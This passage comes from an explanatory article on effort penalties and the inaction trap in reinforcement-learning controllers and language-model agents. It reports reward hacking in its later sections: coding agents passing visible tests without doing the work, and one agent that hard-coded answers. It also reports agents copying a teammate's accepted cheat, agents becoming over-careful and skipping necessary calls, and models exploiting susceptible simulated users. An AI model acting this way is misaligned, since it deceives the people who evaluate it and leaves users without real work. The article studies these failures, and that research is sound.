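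Discounting strengthens the incentive to stay put. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives on step 999 is worth less than 0.01 at the start, while the discounted penalties for driving at full throttle until then add up to almost 10. A controller at full throttle has to reach the goal within about 240 steps to do better than staying put.

We can't tell from the arithmetic how often real learners fall into the trap. Seyde and colleagues tested this in 2021 with three kinds of controller on simulated robots. One could choose any force between the extremes, another could choose full forward, off or full reverse, and the third could choose only full forward or full reverse. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart, walk on two legs and run on four. When the reward gave credit for partial success, all three learned about equally well.

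The researchers then gave the reward only when a robot was already doing fairly well, and subtracted up to 0.5 per step for effort. The two controllers that could choose small or zero forces settled at a total reward of zero. They had learned to save effort instead of searching for the reward. The controller that had to use full force solved the tasks, but kept incurring the penalty for effort it no longer needed.

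That controller escaped because it lost 0.5 per step whatever it did, and a constant loss in runs of fixed length doesn't change which policy is best. The full-force controller also explored the largest area when Seyde and colleagues let a simulated point move without any reward, and a penalty on effort shrank the area that the other controllers explored.

The form of the best policy is a poor guide to how a learner should explore. Seyde and colleagues trained controllers on a pendulum with a penalty on the absolute size of the force. In theory, the best controller for this task uses only full force, no force and full reverse. But a controller limited to those three settings learned much more slowly than one that could choose any force, because it sampled "no force" so often.

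These experiments used only three or four runs per setting, and a penalty of half the maximum reward is heavy. A lighter one might have done no harm. The experiments still show that ordinary learning algorithms fall into the trap on ordinary tasks.

### The inaction trap in language-model agents

The same problem has reappeared with language models that act for a user by running commands on a computer or making phone calls. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) named it the inaction trap. They study penalties for rule violations such as deleting files or calling a user who has asked for no more calls.

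Their account starts from a common way to train such agents. For each task, the agent makes a group of attempts, and training shifts it towards those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and nothing changes. Suppose the score is R = O + βΦ, where O is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Φ scores the steps along the way. Within a group, the variance of the scores is

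Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, O has the same value for all of them, so the only variance left in the reward is β² Var(Φ). If Φ consists of penalties, the agent then learns only from those penalties, and the easiest way to avoid them may be to do nothing.

Li and Shi tested whether penalties produce useless behaviour by training a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. One version of the training only penalised invalid steps and did not reward finished proofs. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, since a model that attempts nothing makes no invalid steps. When the training also gave credit for good steps, two runs still collapsed and one reached perfect success. All three versions without a penalty kept solving problems in every run.

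In a separate experiment, Li and Shi trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They kept the reward for success and added penalties for destructive commands.

| Average over five runs | Reward for success only | Reward for success plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
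| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The agent became more active while doing less damage, so it had not learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing. The small drop in success is within the variation between runs. But the agent solved too few tasks in either case for us to tell whether the penalty would lower the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds. Li and Shi also trained agents on simpler administration and customer-service tasks of their own design, where success stayed high and nearly all episodes had no violations.

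Penalties can teach an agent to avoid necessary actions even when it is rewarded for success. Li and Shi trained agents on a benchmark of airline customer service, with penalties based on general rules such as "confirm before calling". The agents soon stopped making the risky calls, although many customers' requests depended on them. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, with penalties that faded early in training, didn't cause this avoidance, but on average they did no better than training on success alone.

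### Four rules, tested on the car and the heat pump

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct alternative.
4. Make sure the learner can reach the correct behaviour early in training, and choose a target that is hard to game.

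The heat pump example follows rules 1 and 2, because a start is easy to check and the discomfort term gives the controller an incentive to heat. It breaks the second half of rule 4, because running at a capacity of 0.001 avoids a start without heating the house. Rule 3 is doubtful advice here. The alternative to a start is to keep running, so the engineer would be rewarding the controller for every step with the compressor on. In the tank example, such a reward would favour the pump that never stops.

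The car is a harder case. It follows rule 1, because a program can measure throttle exactly, and it nominally follows rule 2, because reaching the goal earns 100. But until the learner first reaches the goal, that reward has no influence on it, and it trains on penalties alone, as the theorem prover did. Applying rule 3 would make things worse, because the alternative to using throttle is standing still. Only rule 4 identifies the fault, which is that early attempts are unlikely to reach the goal.

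The rules fit the car badly because Li and Shi wrote them for actions the agent doesn't need, such as deleting the wrong files. The car needs throttle to climb a hill, and most actuator penalties likewise penalise something the controller needs. For these penalties, rule 2 should require that the learner receive the outcome reward in its early attempts, not just that the engineer include it in the code.

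### Ways out of the trap

The simplest remedy is to start with little or no penalty and raise it once the learner succeeds. Without a penalty, standing still earns the car no more reward than moving, so it keeps moving and may eventually reach the goal. Adding a penalty after that would teach it to use less throttle on the way.

There is encouraging but indirect evidence that introducing a penalty gradually or late in training helps prevent useless behaviour. Ahn and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot did much better when they raised the smoothing weight gradually, but that weight was in the policy's training, not in the reward, and the robot trained at full weight still moved. Lange and colleagues' controller kept its pole balanced when they added a penalty on motor commands late in training, but they did not try the penalty from the beginning.

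Li and Shi do the reverse and fade out their penalties once the agent reliably follows the rules. In one set of file-handling tasks, agents whose penalties and credits stayed at full strength gradually became over-careful, and their episodes grew long. Fading suits rules that the agent can follow with little loss of reward, because it may keep following them after the penalty is gone. Fading would not suit the randomly leaking tank, because the flooding would return.

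Demonstrations help when the learner would almost never find the right behaviour by chance. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent must read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skips either step, the write appears to succeed but does nothing. Every method that relied on reward alone failed completely, even when the instructions stated the rule. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new test case.

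This dramatic result comes from a task that Li and Shi designed to be undiscoverable, so demonstrations may matter less where a learner could succeed by luck. Their effect can also wear off, as it did in an early version of Osei's cleaning robot. For the car, a recording of one successful climb would at least show the learner that the reward of 100 exists, if the algorithm can learn from actions it didn't choose.

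A reward for partial progress can also help the agent learn, if its attempts differ in how far they get. In Li and Shi's file-handling tasks, the agent learned nothing from 65 percent of training updates when only complete success counted, because every attempt in the group had failed. With credits for verified progress and penalties for broken rules, that share fell to 8 percent. But in a software repair test, which measured progress by the share of failing tests the agent fixed, all 156 attempts scored zero, so the agent could not have learned anything from a credit for progress.

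A progress reward suits the car well because different uses of the throttle take it to different heights from the first attempt. An engineer could base a potential on its height and speed, so that backing up the left-hand hill also counts as progress. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the best policy stays the same. Li and Shi's check before training is easy to apply to other machines. The engineer runs the untrained controller a few dozen times and looks at whether any attempt earns more reward than the others, not counting penalties. If none does, the learner could learn only from the actuator penalty, so the engineer should leave it out at first.

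## Do more capable controllers need such penalties less?

When the reward is right but training falls short, a more capable learner should have less need for extra penalties. It would probably escape the inaction trap more often, because more of its early attempts would reach the goal. It would also be less likely to leave a pump running only because it had rarely tried turning it off at the upper levels.

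More capable controllers need such penalties more when the reward favours the useless policy. For example, when a tank rarely leaks, keeping the pump always on earns so little extra reward that only a very good learner would find that policy.

Knowing the purpose of a task is a different ability from optimising harder, and it might help even when the reward is flawed. Language models have learned from text what heaters and pumps are for. A model asked to keep a tank supplied might therefore switch the pump off when the tank is full, even without a penalty. Researchers have mostly tested the two abilities in separate experiments.

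### Larger networks on flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the classic experiments on stronger optimisers, which used four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the controller sets the acceleration of some of the cars. In the pandemic task, it tightens or loosens social distancing each day, and in the glucose task, it gives a diabetic patient insulin every five minutes. The fourth task is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots.

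For these tasks they wrote nine flawed proxies, each of which gave the right things the wrong weights, measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right quantity in too few places. They then varied the number of parameters in the controllers' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
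| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too light | Weight | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too light | Weight | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Quantity | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Fell suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalty on ill health too light | Weight | Did not fall |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Quantity | Fell suddenly |
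| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty on shooting added | Quantity | Did not fall |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces total cost | Quantity | Fell gradually |

Three of the four wrong weights penalized a control action too lightly (acceleration, lane changes and jerky flying), and only the one on lane changes did harm as networks grew. This is mildly reassuring for an engineer who has the right penalties but is unsure of their weights. But network size is only one measure of capability. In Riverraid, training for longer with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

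The sudden falls came from changes in strategy. Where a side road joins a motorway, small networks let their car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the side road permanently, the same behaviour that raised average speed in Laidlaw and colleagues' later tests. An engineer who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much either, since Pan and colleagues found it was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell.

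The glucose proxy in effect lacks a penalty on control actions, because it ignores the cost of insulin. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk but gave more insulin. At 32 cents a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment was more expensive overall. Whether it was worse is debatable. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same task with the patient's health as the true reward, and treated saving money as the flaw.

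The shooting penalty is the reverse case, because the true objective (the game score) did not penalize shooting. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they survived longer and scored more points. Some controllers, however, learned to exploit a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, where it can neither shoot nor crash. Like the heat pump running at a thousandth of its capacity, they avoided the penalty without doing the job.

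### Newer models and cheating

The recent evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from language models that write software, where reward hacking means passing the tests without doing the work. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in cheating by release date, although among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate fell as capability rose. It could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. This is plausible because *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most models cheat more as tasks get harder. A strong model may therefore cheat less on a fixed set of problems only because it can solve them.

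*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agent could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features as a user would. The paper measured hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, building on Skalse and colleagues' idea of a proxy that departs from the true reward. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two rates, but every model had a gap, and further rounds of refinement did not remove it.

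A large gap can come from either cheating or poor engineering. One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the tests it had seen. But a weak model also has a large gap if it builds features honestly and they fail to work together, so part of the improvement in stronger models is ordinary engineering skill.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for cheating directly, by auditing the recorded steps of attempts that passed. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating went up and then down again:

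| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive because the test set-ups differed in what the agents could reach. Still, capability alone can hardly explain a rate that rises by 49 points and then falls by 62 within a few releases. Changes in training or the set-ups seem more likely causes.

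*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) is the closest study to the one by Pan and colleagues, because the researchers trained the models themselves. They took 11 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and rewarded them for satisfying simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do something harmful. When the model played a life coach, larger models exploited these users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). When it gave general advice or discussed politics, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 and +0.72).

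Eshuijs and colleagues trace the reversal to features such as the role the prompt assigns and how clearly it identifies the susceptible users. Safe replies could also earn high rewards, so the reward alone did not determine whether a model replied safely, much like the tie in the tank without the random leak. Habits from earlier training helped determine which replies it gave. Their models were several generations old, so the exact correlations may not hold for current ones.

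A single model's behaviour can also vary greatly with its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and allowed an agent to stop and report the problem. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

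Part of the effect came from knowing how the grading worked. When agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told, although neither group had a cheat to copy. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

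Models differed widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that alignment training may partly explain the difference, but notes that another study ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the other way round. The first cheat was planted in most cases, and the experiments covered only one kind of task. Still, the results make it hard to treat a model's rate of cheating as a fixed quantity that rises or falls with capability.

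### Language models at the heater and fan

In two studies, language models controlled a physical process and were asked to use an actuator sparingly. In *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o ran a small greenhouse, about half a metre across, with a 100-watt heater and a fan. It received the current, outside and target temperatures and chose a heater setting and whether to run the fan. Some versions could also consult past experiments or a program that predicted the temperature.

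The "control penalty" here was a change in the prompt's wording. The usual prompt stressed matching the target temperature exactly, while the penalty prompt prioritized minimal fan use over accuracy. Unlike a penalty used in training, this instruction doesn't reduce any reward or change the model's parameters, and it has no weight to tune.

Fan use fell in every version. The versions with a prediction program cut it most, but they strayed further from the target when the target dropped, because the fan was the main means of cooling. Rasheed and colleagues also found that GPT-4o without any aids used the fan sparingly before it was told to, so the penalty made little difference to it. This modestly supports the hope that a model with some knowledge of heating avoids pointless effort without being told to.

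*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on an enclosure of the same size for about six hours. Without a penalty, Alibaba's Qwen-3 (14 billion parameters) kept the temperature within 0.086 °C of the target on average. GPT-4o and Mistral (7 billion) kept it within 1 °C, and two smaller models never managed the task.

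When the prompt's first priority was to minimize heater use, Qwen-3's average error was 0.098 °C and GPT-4o's was below 0.2 °C. Mistral almost stopped heating, tried to raise the temperature with the fan, and missed the target by 6.5 °C. The two smallest models used the heater more than before. When the penalty was on the fan instead, Qwen-3 held its error to 0.104 °C, but GPT-4o became clearly less accurate, and Mistral let the enclosure overheat.

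Mistral barely heated the enclosure, which is close to what the prompt literally specified. If minimizing heating takes priority over temperature, the best policy is to leave the heater off, just as an excessive on-time penalty keeps the pump off. Qwen-3 and GPT-4o kept the enclosure warm because they treated the instruction as a request for moderation, which is almost certainly what was meant. A reward-trained controller can't reinterpret a penalty this way because it has only the numerical reward to guide it.

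Even so, knowledge of heaters did not prevent all waste. Without a penalty, Qwen-3 ran the fan for long stretches and used more heat than it needed. When it could test its plans with a physics program, it ran the fan only occasionally and used less heat. The program also returned a cost for each plan, which may explain part of the reduction. Every model's ordinary prompt already included an instruction to use smaller settings near the target, so every version had some guidance on effort.

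None of these models was among the strongest available when the two studies appeared. Far more capable models had come out since GPT-4o's release in 2024. The smaller models' failures are therefore weak evidence of what current models would do, though Qwen-3's success suggests that a stronger model could probably manage a box with one heater and one fan.

### A price on tool calls

A language-model agent's control actions include tool calls, such as running a web search or a piece of code. Each call takes time and costs money, and training that rewards only correct answers gives the agent no reason to make fewer. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two sizes of the same model at GAIA, a set of questions that take many steps to research. At least one call was unnecessary in 86 percent of the attempts by the 9-billion-parameter model and 80 percent of those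 by the 27-billion-parameter model, so the larger model was only slightly less likely to make an unnecessary call. It also made more calls per question.

Researchers have therefore put a price on calls during training. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, let the model attempt each question 16 times and adjust the reward for each attempt:

new reward = [d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × extra calls)] × old reward

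Here d is the share of the attempts that failed, and "extra calls" are those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. Suppose β is 1 and a correct attempt makes two extra calls. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeeded, its reward drops from 1 to 0.35; if only 4 did, it drops to 0.78. The penalty is therefore larger on easier questions. Because the formula multiplies the reward, an attempt that earns 0 for a wrong answer gains nothing by making fewer calls, whereas the car in the valley always gains by using less throttle.

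Compared with ordinary training, this cut calls by 18 to 25 percent across three models, and average scores rose by 7 to 10 percent. Too large a β lowered accuracy. Chen, Tang and colleagues also report that larger models have more redundant calls to remove, but their figures only partly support this. On search questions, calls fell by 27 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 21 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, calls fell by 14 percent for the smaller model but rose slightly for the larger one. Over all nine benchmarks, calls fell by 18 percent for both models.

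Ye and colleagues instead fix a budget of calls for each question before training starts. In slightly simplified form, a correct answer earns

1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)), where u = calls ÷ budget + share of the needed evidence never found

The hyperbolic tangent keeps this between 0.5 and 1.5. With γ at 1 and a budget of four calls, an agent that has all the evidence earns 1.23 for answering after two calls and 0.62 for answering after eight. A wrong answer always earns less than 0.5, so making fewer calls can never make up for it. An effort tag in the prompt sets γ, and training on both tags gives one model a mode that makes few calls and a more thorough mode.

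The table shows the percentage of GAIA questions answered correctly, followed by the average number of calls. OTC-PO is an earlier method that compares each attempt with the shortest correct one in its group.

| Model size | No price on calls | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, thrifty | CARE-PO, thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5 / 8.3 | 28.1 / 4.1 | 31.9 / 5.0 | 31.9 / 7.6 |
| 9 billion | 40.2 / 8.3 | 40.6 / 5.0 | 39.8 / 3.4 | 43.8 / 4.4 |
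| 27 billion | 51.3 / 10.7 | 52.1 / 5.6 | 57.4 / 5.2 | 54.7 / 6.1 |

For the 9-billion-parameter model, over half the thrifty mode's saving came from attempts that had previously hit the 20-call limit. Nearly all of those attempts had ended in a wrong answer. The results were worse on four sets of simpler questions, where there was less waste to remove, and the model lost accuracy on all four in both modes.

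The OTC-PO figures for the 27-billion-parameter model come from early in training. After step 300, the model almost stopped using its tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. The two smaller models did not collapse. One possible explanation, which Ye and colleagues do not test, is that a larger model can answer more questions from memory, so the shortest correct attempt often makes no calls and any attempt that does research looks wasteful by comparison. With only one training run at each size, the difference could be chance, but in this case the most capable model needed the most carefully designed penalty.

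Other work also suggests that a flat penalty on tool calls is risky. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC's penalty reduced accuracy by 14.2 percent in one test, while its own difficulty-aware version cut calls by 44 percent and improved accuracy. The two methods allowed different numbers of calls, so the comparison is rough. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes only calls above a limit set somewhat higher than the task needs, such as six calls for a task that needs four. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes calls only on questions that the model can answer without them. These designs resemble the spill penalty on the tank, which applies to pumping only where pumping does no good.

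Answer length follows a similar pattern. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC's efficiency term to the training of a model that checks scientific claims. Tool calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim and answers shrank from 2,760 to 1,362 tokens (word fragments), while accuracy rose by four to five percentage points. But Chen, Tang and colleagues note that earlier work, which penalized length itself uniformly, often hurt performance on problems that need long reasoning.

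Prompting for restraint worked less well than it had in the greenhouse. When Ye and colleagues only stated a call budget in the prompt, the 9-billion-parameter model made slightly more calls and its success rate fell from 40 to 35 percent. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that such prompts do reduce calls, but indiscriminately, and that accuracy falls most on hard tasks.

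### From tool calls to pumps

A language model can often recall what it would otherwise search for, but a tank controller can't fill a tank without pumping, however much it knows. Agents halved their tool calls without losing accuracy because so many of the calls were useless. A tank controller that already switches off at level 3 has no useless pumping left to cut, and pumping any less would soon leave the tank dry.

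Most learned controllers for pumps, jets and motors are also small networks with no information beyond their observations and their reward. Even a much larger network of this kind could not infer that the owner dislikes a wet cellar, so the greenhouse results do not apply to it. The experiments of Pan and colleagues are a much closer match, although they too were simulated. A language model could run the pump directly where one decision a minute is enough, as in the greenhouse, but a drone's motors need new commands many times a second.

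An ordinary learned controller still needs the penalty as it becomes more capable, but it may need a smaller one. In the tank that leaks once in a thousand steps, an on-time penalty of about 0.001 is enough to make switching off at level 3 the best policy. Even a perfect learner would need that penalty, but no more. Weaker learners may need exaggerated weights, like the comfort weight in the Smart Buildings Challenge, which rose to about 200 times the shadow price.

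A reward that was safe with the old learner may have been safe only because that learner was weak. An engineer who upgrades the learning algorithm or enlarges the network should therefore compare the new controller with a simple handwritten rule again, measuring spilled water and electricity use as well as the training reward.
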